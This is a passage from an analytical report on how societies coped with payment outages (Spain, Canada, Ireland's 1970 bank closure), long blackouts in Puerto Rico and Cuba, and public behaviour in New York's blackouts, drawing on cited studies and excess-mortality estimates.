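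Each dataset has other gaps. The two commercial banks' data cover only their own customers, and BBVA sorted people by where they lived, which may not be where they shopped. The central bank's figures have no regional breakdown. None of the three datasets can be used to tell a failed payment from a closed shop or a customer who stayed at home.

This makes it hard to say how much of the fall was a payment problem. Cremades and colleagues think most of it came from shops being unable to trade, since many small ones had no power for their tills and scales and closed. In *Keep calm and carry cash*, an article for the European Central Bank (ECB), Faella and Zamora-Pérez (2025) put more weight on payments. They write that digital payment systems failed across the peninsula and that cash became the only means of payment for many people. Their account fits small shops and mobile payments, which fell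 by over 75% on the popular Bizum service. But it overstates the trouble at large stores, and cash was no use at shops that had closed.

Where cash helped, people needed to have it already. According to an ECB survey, about 39% of Spaniards kept a cash reserve at home. After the power returned, withdrawals were more than double the normal level for two days, and Faella and Zamora-Pérez calculate that people took out more than they needed to replace what they had spent. Banks and security firms restocked the cash machines with help from the central bank, collecting 15% more cash from it than on the same days of 2024.

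### Canada, July 2022: a network failure with the lights on

In Canada's outage, a network failed but the electricity stayed on. The core network of Rogers, a large telecommunications company, failed at 4:58 a.m. on 8 July 2022. More than 12 million customers lost phone or internet service until about 7 a.m. the next day, according to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review that the telecommunications regulator published. The review traced the failure to a configuration error during an upgrade, which flooded the main routers with data until they crashed, according to BIV's *CRTC posts independent report on Rogers outage, says company made necessary changes*.

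Interac, Canada's domestic debit network, depended on Rogers, so debit cards stopped working in shops and online during the Rogers outage. Canadians used Interac's services about 20 million times a day (Interac, 2022). Vixio's *Rogers Outage Met With Ministerial Action, Interac Adds Backup Supplier* reports that the failure affected most of Canada's banks and that several said their cash machines were down. This was a common-mode failure because the banks shared one payment network, which relied on one carrier.

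Shops could still open and take other forms of payment. IT World Canada reported that merchants turned away customers paying by debit, but most businesses were still accepting cash and credit cards, according to iPhone in Canada's *Can't Send Interac e-Transfers?* (2022), written the same day. *Post-COVID, Canadian Merchants Stay Committed to Cash* (Greene, 2023) describes a Bank of Canada survey of about 500 small and medium-sized merchants, almost all of which took cash. The outage was therefore hardest on people who carried only a debit card. Interac promised to add a second network supplier. This was a sensible remedy, but Spain's instant transfers later showed that two suppliers can have trouble at the same time.

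### Ireland without its main banks

Payments in Spain and Canada returned to normal within about a day. In Ireland, a dispute with staff closed the main group of banks from 1 May to 17 November 1970. These banks had 640 branches and held about 60% of all deposits. Krueger (2018), in *Money and Credit*, used surveys from the period to explain how trade continued.

Shops collected banknotes every day and had nowhere to deposit them, while factories needed banknotes to pay wages. So a factory would write a cheque to a shop in exchange for cash, which its workers would then spend in shops again. Customers who had no cash also paid by cheque. Nobody could clear these cheques until the banks reopened, so each one was in effect an IOU with no fixed payment date. It helped that people had seen the closure coming and withdrawn money in advance, that some smaller banks stayed open, and that shops accepted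 British pounds at face value.

Relying on uncleared cheques was laborious, and it became riskier the longer it lasted. *The cheque republic* (Norman and Zimmerman, 2016) reports that 60% of firms diverted staff to managing payments. One builder with ten employees said he would have had thirty if the banks had stayed open, and that he spent half of each week finding cash for wages. Norman and Zimmerman estimate that uncleared cheques totalled over £3,000 million. Krueger gives a higher estimate, almost three times Ireland's annual GDP.

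Krueger explains the growing risk with a condition that each person or firm had to meet on the day the banks reopened:

(1 − f)R + D + C + O ≥ W

Here R is the value of the cheques received, f the share of them that will bounce, D the deposits frozen in the bank, C cash, O the overdraft the bank is likely to allow, and W the value of the cheques written. Each month the banks stay closed adds to R and W but leaves D and O unchanged. Savings that would cover a few weeks of cheques are small beside a year's worth, so in a long closure a cautious person tries to receive more in cheques than they write. Not everyone can succeed, because every cheque one person writes is received by another. If they all cut their spending to try, they reduce one another's income and have to cut again.

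Krueger thinks the banks reopened before Ireland reached that point, but that the country was getting closer to it. About 60% of the retailers surveyed said they would have kept accepting cheques only for a limited time, or were unsure how far they would have done so. Settling the cheques afterwards also depended on the banks' leniency. Their lending to the private sector rose by about 21% between February 1970 and April 1971, as they granted overdrafts to cover cheques that would otherwise have bounced.

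Historians disagree about how much trade Ireland lost. Norman and Zimmerman cite a 1978 study by Antoin Murphy as finding no evidence of harm to retail sales in 1970, while Krueger cites it as finding a significant fall in two months out of seven. There is better evidence about food from a shorter closure in 1966, which shut more than 99% of commercial bank branches for three months. *Banks and the Economy* (Horgan, Kenny and Lennard, 2026) reports that sales of groceries, meat and other non-durable goods were 2% lower in May, 2.9% lower in June and 0.5% lower in July than in April, just before the closure began. Fresh meat sales fell the most of any category, and many livestock markets stopped trading because buyers lacked cash and credit. The economy grew by 0.8% that year, against official forecasts of 3.8%, but a British seamen's strike in the same months makes it hard to isolate the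 effect of the bank closure.

### Whether people would improvise again

Popular accounts cite Ireland as proof that people quickly invent their own credit when payments fail. The volume of cheques supports this claim, as does the fact that accounts staff at Dunnes, a large chain of stores, cashed cheques for people they mostly did not know.

Others think this worked only because shops knew their customers and had goods to sell. John Dempsey, a publican near Dublin, held thousands of pounds in cheques in 1970 but took them only from regulars: "I refuse strangers." In 1966, notices restricting cheques to known customers appeared within days. Horgan and colleagues found that by mid-June the manager of a Dublin department store was giving credit only to his safest customers and had lost the rest of his credit trade. Trust was also much weaker across borders, and English and Scottish banks refused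 Irish cheques from the start.

The second reading fits the evidence better, although the Dunnes example shows that shopkeepers did not always need to know the customer. But they needed to believe that a bank would eventually honour the cheque, and in 1970 nobody doubted that the banks were solvent or that their records were intact. Food also kept arriving. Fewer than 10% of the manufacturers surveyed had to reduce imports because of payment problems, and the closure did not affect the shops' electricity. The outages in Spain and Canada offer little help in choosing between the readings, because both were short and card data would not show whether a shopkeeper let a neighbour pay later.

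A country can probably keep buying food for months after losing most of its banking services, though at a rising cost, if shops stay open and people expect the banks to return. Corrupted account records would be more dangerous than a bank closure, because nobody could be sure what a promise to pay was worth. A long blackout would also be worse than a closure, because freezers and fuel pumps need electricity, which credit cannot replace, and farms and food factories would eventually run short of supplies.

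### Cash reserves and offline cards

Most official advice assumes an interruption of a few days. Authorities in the Netherlands, Austria and Finland suggest households keep roughly €70 to €100 in cash per person, or enough for about 72 hours of essentials, according to Faella and Zamora-Pérez. González Constán, who works in the Banco de España's cash department, also advises people to keep a small amount at home. Payment Expert (2026) reports that the Riksbank recommends having several means of payment, including cards from different networks. In 2025 the Riksbank also backed a proposal to require essential businesses, such as supermarkets and health care providers, to accept cash.

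Sweden has gone furthest with offline card payments. Since 1 July 2026, customers there have been able to buy food, medicine and, at staffed stations, fuel by card when data connections fail for up to seven days. The customer inserts a physical card (one stored on a phone does not work) and enters a PIN, and the chip approves the purchase up to a set amount without contacting the bank. The terminal stores the payment and sends it once the connection returns. The Riksbank's *Offline card payments* (2026) lists seven card issuers in the scheme, as well as Visa, Mastercard, and the main grocery and pharmacy chains. The Riksbank's contingency rules bind some participants, but most joined voluntarily, as its governor, Erik Thedéen, acknowledged in *Offline card payments should be possible no later than 1 July 2026* (2025). Iceland introduced a similar arrangement in the same month, with a standard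 limit of 50,000 krónur per card, according to RegAlert's *Offline card payments* (2026).

Spain has not yet gone as far, but some of its large retailers already accept offline payments during brief network failures. Cremades and colleagues suggest extending this to smaller shops. Banks would have to change the settings on their cards, and all parties would have to agree on who bears the loss if a customer turns out to have no money. Cremades and colleagues consider generators for cash machines expensive and hard to secure, and would instead place a few protected machines in critical locations.

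Offline payment replaces the shop's connection to the bank but not its electricity. A terminal like those in Spain needs recharging after about a day of normal use, so in a power cut it could stop working well before offline payment's seven-day limit. Offline payment would probably not help either if the bank's approval system stayed online but wrongly refused valid cards, because the terminal would still be getting responses and nothing would trigger offline mode.

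## Puerto Rico and Cuba: blackouts that last months or keep returning

Spain and Portugal restored power within a day because their lines and power stations still worked. Most of the largest blackouts on record lasted much longer, usually because a storm had destroyed the lines. Rhodium Group estimated the customer-hour totals in the table.

| Blackout | Size | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Typhoon Haiyan, Philippines, 2013 | 6.1 billion customer-hours | Crews rebuilt the lines over several months |
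| Hurricane Maria, Puerto Rico and US Virgin Islands, 2017–18 | 3.4 billion customer-hours by April 2018 | Crews rebuilt the lines, with federal money and help from mainland utilities |
| India, July 2012 | 2.5 billion customer-hours | Operators restarted the grid after each of two failures |
| Venezuela, March 2019 | Most of the country, for up to a week | Operators restarted the grid after several failed attempts, but blackouts returned that month |
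| Auckland, New Zealand, 1998 | The central business district, for about five weeks | The utility built a temporary overhead line to replace failed cables |

Maria's second place is uncertain because Rhodium estimates that Typhoon Bopha, which hit the Philippines in 2012, caused 3.2 billion lost customer-hours. The speed of repair matters as much as the number of people affected. Cyclone Sidr cut power to 75 million people in Bangladesh in 2007, more than twenty times the population of Puerto Rico, but caused less than half as many lost customer-hours as Maria because power returned much sooner.

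### 328 days in Puerto Rico

Hurricane Maria reached Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017, two weeks after Hurricane Irma had left about 1.1 million people there without electricity. Hosein reports in *Powerless*, a case study for the Columbia Climate School, that all 3.4 million residents lost power, water and mobile phone service. A month later, 89% still had no electricity. The last neighbourhood got power back after 328 days, in mid-August 2018.

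Rhodium's total of lost customer-hours stops in April 2018, when about 53,000 customers still had no power. Even if all of them had waited until August for power, the total would have grown by about 160 million customer-hours, or less than 5%. Most of the loss came in the first few months, when much of the island was blacked out.

The main obstacle was the transmission network, not the power stations. Four of the large plants were running again by 5 October, but few working lines could carry their power. The wind, falling trees and some 40,000 landslides had brought down or damaged about 80% of the overhead transmission network. Geography made this worse. About 80% of generating capacity was on the south coast and demand was highest around San Juan in the north, so the lines between them had to cross mountains more than a kilometre high.

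Accounts of the damage to the smaller lines differ. Hosein repeats a claim that 80% of all utility poles fell, but also cites an engineering study that found damage to at least 10% of the poles in the local distribution network, or more than 50,000 poles. Earlier hurricanes damaged 1–3%.

Puerto Rico's grid was in poor condition before the storms. The public utility, PREPA, owed about $9 billion. A 2016 austerity plan had cut its maintenance budget by 30%, and vegetation had overgrown 60% of the transmission lines. About 60% of the generating equipment was about 50 years old. According to one assessment Hosein cites, only 15% of the lines could withstand the winds of a Category 4 hurricane like Maria.

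Debt also delayed the arrival of crews. American utilities normally lend one another workers after a storm under mutual aid agreements, as they did in Florida after Irma. PREPA did not ask for this help because, its chief executive said, it could not repay the other utilities. Instead it hired private contractors, including Whitefish Energy, a Montana firm that had two employees when Maria struck. Under its $300 million contract, Whitefish charged $319 an hour for each line worker, compared with $63 under mutual aid. Crews from around the country eventually came, but their trucks and most of the heavy equipment had to travel by sea rather than by road.

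The recovery from a later storm suggests that the destruction of the lines accounted for most of the delay after Maria. Hurricane Fiona, a category one storm when it crossed the island in 2022, also caused an island-wide blackout, but the company then running the lines restored 95% of service in 18 days. After Maria it took more than six months to reach a similar level. When Fiona hit, the island was still poor, far from the mainland, and using much of the same old equipment. Some of the difference may be due to the new operator and to repairs made since 2017.

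### Phones, water and government

One month after Maria, 58% of Puerto Rico had no phone service and 44% had no water. By the end of the year, more than 90% of mobile service was back and 14% of people lacked tap water. Hosein puts the share still without electricity at 45%, and Rhodium puts it at 55%. The phone network could recover before the grid because generators can power mobile masts and exchanges for as long as someone delivers fuel. Many hospitals also relied on generators, as 25 of the island's 69 still had no grid connection around the end of the first month.

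The loss of communications also made it harder to organize help. After Irma, the government had already struggled to reach Vieques and Culebra, two small islands off the east coast. Maria then cut off phones across all 78 municipalities, which made it hard for residents to ask for fuel or medicine and for officials to learn which towns needed them.

Government continued to operate, though often badly. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that FEMA, the federal disaster agency, had mismanaged the distribution of supplies, and Puerto Rico's government awarded almost half of its repair contracts without bidding. But Congress and the FBI still investigated the Whitefish contract, and PREPA's chief executive resigned in November. Puerto Rico lost most of its services for weeks, but the institutions that could restore them survived, partly because many were on the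 mainland.

### Counting the dead

The government first counted 64 deaths from Hurricane Maria. The count was so low because Puerto Rico had not adopted the federal procedure for certifying deaths that a disaster causes indirectly before the hurricane hit, according to *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* (Cowan, Zavala and colleagues, 2025). If a diabetic died because a pharmacy had no working refrigerator for insulin, the death certificate might mention only diabetes.

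Researchers at George Washington University, working for the Puerto Rican government, compared registered deaths with a statistical model's estimate of how many people would have died without the hurricane. They allowed for the many people who had left the island. They estimated 2,975 excess deaths up to February 2018, with an interval of 2,658 to 3,290.

A team led from Harvard surveyed 3,299 households instead of relying on death certificates. Interviewers asked who had died, and the researchers applied the resulting death rate to the whole island, which gave an estimate of 4,645 excess deaths by the end of 2017. Few of the households had lost anyone, so a handful more or fewer deaths in the sample would have changed the estimate by thousands. Its confidence interval runs from 793 to 8,498 and includes the George Washington estimate.

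Cowan and colleagues used a simpler method. They counted 18,510 deaths from 13 September 2017 to 31 March 2018, compared with 16,860 in the same months a year earlier.

| Source | Method | Period | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| First official count | Death certificates | To the end of 2017 | 64 |
| George Washington University | Registered deaths against a model | September 2017 to February 2018 | 2,975 |
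| Harvard survey | Household interviews | 20 September to 31 December 2017 | 4,645 |
| Cowan and colleagues | Registered deaths against the previous year | 13 September 2017 to 31 March 2018 | 1,650 |

The figure of 1,650 excess deaths looks low partly because the island's population had shrunk. The population estimates behind the paper's death rates imply a fall of about 3% between the two periods. At the earlier death rate, the smaller population would have had about 16,300 deaths, which would put the excess at about 2,200. Even this is probably too low, because the paper uses yearly averages, which understate the temporary drop in population as people left after the storm and came back within months. A single previous year is also a weak baseline, since deaths that year may have been unusually high or low.

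A review that Cowan and colleagues cite examined the estimates and concluded that 3,000 to 3,500 people may have died by early spring 2018, after accounting for people who left Puerto Rico. A toll of around 3,000 is therefore the best supported. Harvard's estimate of 4,645 is compatible with that toll, but newspapers often quoted it as though it were a count.

### Deaths from the storm and deaths from the blackout

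Wind, floods and landslides kill mostly through injuries, which death certificates record as accidents. In the data of Cowan and colleagues, accidental deaths rose by 62, from 527 to 589, while deaths from natural causes rose by 1,721. (The total excess is smaller because fewer deaths had an undetermined cause.) Deaths rose by 367 for cardiovascular disease, 232 for Alzheimer's disease, 200 for diabetes and 157 for sepsis. Cancer deaths fell by 126, possibly because some patients died sooner of something else.

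These figures suggest that most of the dead were sick or elderly people who could not get the care they needed. In the Harvard survey, relatives attributed about a third of the deaths after the storm to delayed or interrupted care. But care can fail for several reasons at once, and only some of them come from a lack of electricity. A patient with heart disease might have had no working lift, no open pharmacy, no passable road and no way to call an ambulance.

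Dialysis is the clearest case of dependence on power, because the machines need electricity and large amounts of clean water, and most patients need them several times a week. According to Cowan and colleagues, many patients in Puerto Rico used one of two sites, each with 2,000 to 4,000 patients. Deaths recorded as end-stage kidney disease rose from 490 to 556, and the risk per person rose by 17% (interval 4% to 32%). The 66 additional deaths are only 4% of the total excess. This count may understate the harm, since a dialysis patient's death certificate may list diabetes or heart failure instead. But such a small rise among thousands of vulnerable patients suggests that most of them still got treatment somewhere.

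The blackout probably contributed to a large part of the excess deaths, and possibly to most of them, but researchers cannot use death certificates to separate its effect from that of lost water, blocked roads and damaged homes. The evidence from Spain, where the power failed without a storm, covers less than a day, so it is of little use for judging what happens after weeks without power.

### Eight collapses in Cuba

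One storm caused a very long blackout in Puerto Rico, whereas Cuba's grid collapsed eight times between March and September 2026, and operators restarted it each time. *Nuevo apagón total en Cuba por el colapso del sistema eléctrico* (2026), from the independent Cuban news site 14ymedio, dates the collapses to 16 and 21 March, 6, 10 and 14 July, 2 and 3 August, and 18 September. The 6 July collapse left 9.6 million people without power, according to the South China Morning Post's *More hardship in fuel-starved Cuba, hit by third nationwide blackout this year* (2026).

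News reports do not all count eight failures. Jamaica Observer's *Cuba works to restore power after another blackout* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, calls the September failure the seventh of the year, and CBS News' *Cuba's power grid collapses again, leaving millions without electricity* (2026) says "at least the sixth". The most likely reason is that the 3 August collapse came while operators were still recovering from the one the night before, so it can count as a new blackout or as a failed restart.

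The September failure began at 1:52 p.m., when a 220-kilovolt line between Matanzas and Cienfuegos disconnected in bad weather. A second line from Matanzas followed, and the grid split into eastern and western parts. Morales (2026) reports in *Cuba's Power Grid Faces Slow Recovery After Eighth Nationwide Blackout in 2026* that the west lost power first and the east followed within five minutes. Neither half could keep running without the other, so the split did not confine the failure to one side, as it might have.

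Cuban engineers restart the grid with black starts, as their Spanish colleagues did, beginning with small engines, hydroelectric plants and solar parks. After the collapse of 10 July, they reconnected the whole country by 6:30 a.m. on 12 July, according to Torres (2026) in *Cuban National Power Grid Restored After Countrywide Blackout*. The August restart was harder. A frequency oscillation undid the first attempt, and the grid was not fully restored until 4 August, about 37 hours after the first collapse, according to Castillo (2026) in *The Cuban Electric Company Announces Restoration of National Power Grid*.

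### Fuel and old power stations

Cuba is still severely short of oil after its grid restarts. The country needs a little over 100,000 barrels a day and produces about 40,000, according to news agency EFE's figures in Libertad Digital's *Cuba registra su octavo apagón nacional de 2026 tras una nueva desconexión* (2026). Fuel has been running out since January, when President Trump threatened tariffs on any country that supplied the island with oil, according to *Cuba plunged into 3rd nationwide blackout in 2 weeks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

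The power stations are also worn out. Cuba's energy minister has acknowledged a lack of spare parts and decades of decay. Castillo reports that the largest plant, Antonio Guiteras, had no major maintenance after 2010 and shut down unexpectedly at least 17 times in the first seven months of 2026.

AFP counts 12 national blackouts in Cuba since late 2024, seven of them in 2026. Five happened in the roughly 14 months before the fuel cutoff and seven in the nearly nine months after it began, about twice the rate. The old plants were therefore enough to bring down the grid while some imported fuel was still arriving, and the cutoff probably made collapses more frequent. Further wear on the plants could explain part of the increase.

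A shortage makes collapse more likely because it leaves no reserve. *Cuba Faces Increased Power Outages with Another Generator Out of Service* (Garcia, 2026) reports that the state utility expected to have 1,105 MW available on the evening of 23 November 2026, against a demand of 2,800 MW. The Guiteras plant has a nominal capacity of 250 MW, more than a fifth of that supply. When a plant of this size stops, no spare generator can take over, and other plants will stop too unless the utility sheds load immediately. On 14 July, a fault at a single generating unit in the east caused what the utility called a sudden frequency change, and the whole country lost power.

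The shortage persisted through the autumn. In mid-October, The Rio Times' *Cuba Energy Crisis Explained* (2026) still listed eight national collapses. On 25 October, a line failure cut off the provinces of Santiago de Cuba and Guantánamo, according to The Rio Times' *Cuba Grid Fails Again in 2 Eastern Provinces* (2026). The evening shortfall in November ranged from 1,695 to 1,922 MW, which was more than half of demand. The record was 2,208 MW, set on 25 June, according to Aguilar's *Cuba Faces Historic Power Outages as Electrical Deficit Exceeds 2,200 MW* (2026). Solar parks now supply up to about 700 MW at midday, but this doesn't help in the evening, when demand peaks.

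### Living with a grid that keeps failing

For many Cubans the daily cuts are worse than the national collapses. Libertad Digital reports cuts of more than 20 hours a day, and of several days in some places. A household that normally has power for only four hours a day loses eight hours of supply in a two-day national blackout. If its daily cuts lasted a year, it would spend 7,300 hours without electricity, nearly as long as the last neighbourhood in Puerto Rico to get power back.

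Even a few hours of power each day help, because people can refill tanks and charge batteries. One woman in central Havana told 14ymedio in September that she had just enough time to charge her lamps and a power station before the grid failed again. Many families have bought solar panels and portable batteries, and electric tricycles have replaced much of the public transport.

Cuban hospitals get power first. The day after the September collapse, all 45 hospitals in Havana had electricity, while fewer than half of the city's customers did. Only six of Havana's 18 main water pumping systems were working, according to Morales. Despite this priority for hospitals, officials have cancelled tens of thousands of operations this year, the Associated Press reports. The AP gives no estimate of deaths, so the harm to health cannot be compared directly with Puerto Rico's.

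Backup generators, which kept phones and hospitals going after Maria, are a weaker safeguard in Cuba because they depend on the same scarce fuel as the grid. In August, generator failures at the phone company interrupted some mobile service. On the day of the September collapse, Havana's piped gas pressure was also too low for cooking, so many residents lost both of their usual ways to cook.

Cubans have protested the cuts, including in May, after days of continuous blackouts, and in June, in Havana and Santiago de Cuba. The state has kept control, and 14ymedio wrote in a September headline that Cuba's repressive system, unlike its electrical one, never collapses. Emigration is harder to connect with the blackouts, because Cuba lost about a tenth of its population between the end of 2021 and the end of 2023, before the national collapses began, and people had many other reasons to leave in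 the wider economic crisis.

### What outside help can and cannot do

Cuban engineers have restarted their grid in about two days, while Puerto Rico needed 11 months to reconnect its last customers. Cuba was faster because its lines were still standing and didn't need rebuilding, so the difference doesn't show that Cuba copes better. After restarting the grid, Cuba still had too little power to supply it. Puerto Rico had enough generating capacity within weeks but almost no way to deliver the power.

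Puerto Rico could restore power because the United States, with about a hundred times its population, paid for the repairs and supplied many of the workers. The first year's work on the grid cost an estimated $3.8 billion. Outside money has been less successful at preventing more blackouts. Hosein reports two more island-wide blackouts in 2018, another after an earthquake in January 2020, and the one caused by Fiona. By 2025, Puerto Rico had spent only $24.5 billion of the roughly $55 billion FEMA had allocated, partly because the agency had not made clear which projects qualified.

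Cuba could buy fuel and spare parts if it had the money and if other countries were willing to sell. Tankers can still reach its ports, and foreign refineries still work. Its case shows that a blackout can persist for political and financial reasons even when the rest of the world is intact. Undamaged regions may not help even when they are able to, although people who expect failures to stay limited sometimes assume that they will.

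Help can also run short when two places need it at once. Irma devastated the US Virgin Islands two weeks before Maria, and FEMA sent them most of the tarpaulins and water from its Caribbean warehouse, so little was left when Maria reached Puerto Rico. The mainland could still send more, but slowly. If a shared fault damaged equipment in many countries in the same week, each would want to keep its own line crews and spare transformers, and a recovery like Puerto Rico's could take much longer than 328 days.

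## How people behaved in three New York blackouts

Predictions about long blackouts often assume that people will rob and fight one another once services fail. New York City lost almost all its power in 1965, 1977 and 2003, which allows a rare comparison. New Yorkers mostly helped one another in 1965 and 2003, but in 1977 crowds looted shops in many parts of the city.

| | November 1965 | July 1977 | August 2003 |
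|---|---|---|---|
| Start | About 5:30 p.m. | 9:36 p.m. | Just after 4 p.m. |
| Length in New York | About 12 hours | About 25 hours | About 29 hours |
| People without power | 30 million across the Northeast | 9 million in and around the city | 50 million in the US and Canada |
| Looting | Negligible | 1,809 incidents of looting and vandalism | Scattered |
| Deaths | None reported | Two known | About 90 excess deaths |

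Most of the figures for 1965 and 1977 come from *Impact Assessment of the 1977 New York City Blackout* (Corwin and Miles, 1978), a study for the US Department of Energy. The Blackout History Project, an archive at George Mason University, describes a spirit of cooperation in 1965 that was unusual in everyday city life. According to The Village Voice's *The Night the Lights Went Out on Broadway*, nothing like the looting of 1977 happened during the 1965 blackout, and BackStory's *In Plain Sight* describes a pronounced drop in crime that night.

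During the 1977 blackout, police arrested about 3,000 people, compared with some 650 on a normal day. Firefighters dealt with 1,037 fires, and 436 police officers were among the injured. Corwin and Miles put the cost of the blackout at at least $350 million and attribute almost half of it to looting and arson. *Lights Out* (Johansmeyer, 2025), a study of blackouts and unrest, cites them as attributing up to 80% to looting and arson. That figure is close to the share they give for all indirect costs, which also include new equipment for the electric company.

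Even in the 1977 blackout, the police estimated that only 10–20% of emergency calls required a patrol car. The emergency number received 45,000 calls in the first eight hours, compared with 17,700 on a normal day. Some callers were stuck in lifts or needed dialysis, and one nursing home asked for a police car's battery to start its generator.

In 2003, residents were directing traffic at most junctions within minutes, and City Journal's *Summer of Sanity* describes a pub owner grilling free hot dogs for anyone hungry. There was some looting, and The New York Sun's *Sea Change* mentions that a young man fell to his death from a Brooklyn roof while people were looting a shoe shop. But the newspaper reported little resemblance to the 1977 blackout.

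The orderly blackout of 2003 was still deadly. The next morning the mayor reported one death, but *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* cites a later study that found about 90 excess deaths, a rise of 28%. Lifts stopped, pharmacies closed and ambulances took longer to arrive. Water pumps also failed in buildings of more than six floors, according to *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents*. The official count for 1977 is probably too low as well. The city recorded 257 deaths from all causes on 14 July, compared with an average of 198 a day earlier that month. Heat may explain much of this increase, because daily deaths reached 298 one week later, when the power was back but the weather was hotter.

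### Why only 1977 brought mass looting

The time of day may explain why there was more looting in the 1977 blackout than in those of 1965 and 2003. Slate's *Where Have All the Looters Gone* (2003) points out that the 2003 blackout began with more than four hours of daylight left, which gave police and security guards time to prepare. Darkness alone cannot explain the difference, because the 1965 blackout began after sunset and lasted most of a November night, and some looters in 1977 carried on into the next day. It is more plausible that the hour mattered because many shopkeepers were still at work when the lights went out in 1965 but had gone home by 9:36 p.m., when the 1977 blackout began.

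Others blame the looting on poverty and unemployment. New York had come close to bankruptcy in 1975, and many of its residents were out of work. In East Harlem, community leaders deplored the looting but called the instinct to grab understandable, according to City Limits' *Blackout Illuminates Problems in City's Neighborhoods* (1977). *Geography of Civility Revisited* (Wohlenberg, 1982) compared zones of the city and found that the number of poor residents accounted for half of the variation in the number of looted stores. That is a large share, but populous zones tend to have both more poor residents and more shops to loot.

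Wohlenberg warns that the arrests overrepresented the more stable working-class residents, so they are a poor guide to who looted. About 45% of the people arrested had jobs, compared with 30% of a sample of defendants from the weeks before, but this difference is therefore weak evidence against the poverty explanation.

Trust in the authorities may also have mattered. *Predictors of Looting in Selected Neighborhoods of New York City* (Genevie, Kaplan and colleagues, 1987) found more looting where residents had a negative view of the police and the courts, and less where neighbours were close and supported one another. Looting also rose with unemployment and violent crime. These conditions tend to occur together, so the effect of trust is hard to isolate.

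Police commanders sent large forces to guard expensive shopping areas in Manhattan but left many local shopping streets, where the need was greatest, with little or no protection. Slate says only 8,000 of the city's 25,000 officers reported for duty, while Corwin and Miles put the number on duty at 17,411. The figures may cover different hours. The historian Fred Siegel told The New York Sun that the difference by 2003 was that the city had restored a sense of civil order.

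Johansmeyer's account combines several of these explanations. Grievances are common and seldom cause riots by themselves, but an emergency can inflame them and make acting on them less risky, for example by overwhelming the police. This fits 1977 well but is less useful for prediction, as Johansmeyer concedes when he contrasts 1977 with the calm of 1965. Poverty and distrust probably explain where the looting happened better than why it happened that night, since New York had poor neighbourhoods in all three years. Three blackouts are too few to show how much each cause contributed.

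### What disaster sociologists found

Sociologists began to study behaviour in disasters systematically after the Second World War. According to *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (Lawson, 2011), the American military paid for much of the early work because it feared that civilians would collapse under atomic attack. Around 1950, Charles Fritz and colleagues at the University of Chicago sent teams to the sites of tornadoes, explosions and other disasters to interview survivors. Quarantelli, who had worked on those studies, co-founded the Disaster Research Center in 1963. Its teams went to disaster areas soon after each disaster to interview officials and residents and collect documents.

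These researchers concluded that panic is rare. They defined it as fear so strong that people stop thinking rationally, abandon their social ties and put themselves or others in more danger. Running from a burning building does not count. This narrow definition explains part of their disagreement with popular accounts, since journalists often call any visible fear "panic".

They also found that survivors do most of the early rescue work, before professional help arrives. Quarantelli described how people in Hiroshima began searching for victims within minutes of the atomic bomb. Within a day, employees of 12 banks had gathered in one surviving branch and started making payments. New groups often form to meet a need that no organization is meeting. Examples include the residents who directed traffic in 2003 and, on a much larger scale, the boat crews and others who helped nearly half a million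 people leave Lower Manhattan on 11 September 2001.

Looting in disasters is also uncommon, and it differs from looting in riots. Corwin and Miles, summarizing work by Quarantelli and Russell Dynes, write that people who steal for personal gain after a disaster usually act alone and in secret, and many come from outside the area. Neighbours tend to accept the taking of food or medical supplies because they temporarily regard such goods as common property. In a riot, local people loot openly and in groups, sometimes as families, and those taking part treat it as normal. New York's looters in 1977 behaved like rioters, so the rarity of looting after floods and earthquakes offers only limited reassurance about blackouts, which can set off a riot in a city already close to one.

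The research has limits too. Interviewers talk to survivors who are willing to speak, and who may remember kindness more readily than theft. Quarantelli also restricted his conclusion about looting to typical disasters in "modern, Western-type societies".

### When officials fear disorder

Disaster sociologists argue that officials who expect the public to panic can do harm by withholding information people need or assigning rescuers to guard property. After Hurricane Katrina, the mayor of New Orleans moved about 1,500 police officers from search and rescue to stopping looters while people were still waiting on roofs. Kathleen Tierney, a later director of the Disaster Research Center, and her colleagues found that reports of looting and violence in the city had been greatly exaggerated.

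Lawson cites a Second World War study of bombed civilians, which found that excessive precautions against panic did more to weaken social bonds and make people anxious than the bombing did. Such precautions do the most direct harm when they involve force. After the San Francisco earthquake of 1906, soldiers shot 16 people as looters. In New York in 1977, the police commissioner ordered officers not to shoot looters, which probably saved lives.

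But officials can also underestimate the risk of disorder. Owners of small shops in Brooklyn and the Bronx needed more protection in 1977, and assuming that everyone would cooperate would not have helped them. The research supports continuing rescues and keeping the public informed, while preparing for trouble in places where relations with the police are already bad.

Spain's blackout of April 2025 suggests that people can behave well even when they are dissatisfied with the government's communication. Spain's state polling institute, CIS, published a survey five days later in which 88.2% of respondents rated the behaviour of their neighbours and others they met as good or very good, and 3.8% as bad or very bad. CIS's *88.2% positively valued civic behavior during the blackout* (2025) also reports that 78% had not been afraid, although about 60% thought the government had given too little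 information. More than a quarter believed that someone had caused the blackout deliberately. The blackout was short, and the survey measured people's impressions rather than crimes.

### Whether infrastructure failure leads to social collapse

Lawson assumes for the sake of argument that a cyberattack could disable infrastructure on a large scale, and asks whether society would then collapse. His main precedent is strategic bombing. In the 1920s, military theorists such as B. H. Liddell Hart argued that modern societies were so interdependent that air raids would quickly paralyse them. When New York's blackouts in the 1930s caused little disorder, the theorists replied that a deliberate attack would be different. The raids of the Second World War killed huge numbers of people and destroyed many cities, but societies did not collapse. Lawson thinks that modern predictions of "cyber-doom"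 repeat the theorists' mistake by treating the absence of evidence as unimportant.

Lawson is right that the predictions lack a historical example, but his evidence has gaps. His discussion of blackouts moves from the 1930s to 2003 without mentioning 1977, and he writes that few if any people died in 2003. Bombing is also an imperfect test of life without infrastructure. Lawson notes that Britain, Germany and Italy all generated more electricity during the war, so their citizens endured destruction while many essential services were still running.

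Johansmeyer counted 22 cases since 1970 in which a natural disaster led to civil unrest, while earlier studies had counted 176 and 225. His narrower definition probably explains part of the gap, since it excludes minor, peaceful demonstrations and requires violence or openly political unrest. Even the highest count is small compared with the thousands of natural disasters in that period. But these counts cover all kinds of unrest after natural disasters, so they are only indirect evidence about blackouts, and they would miss most ordinary theft.

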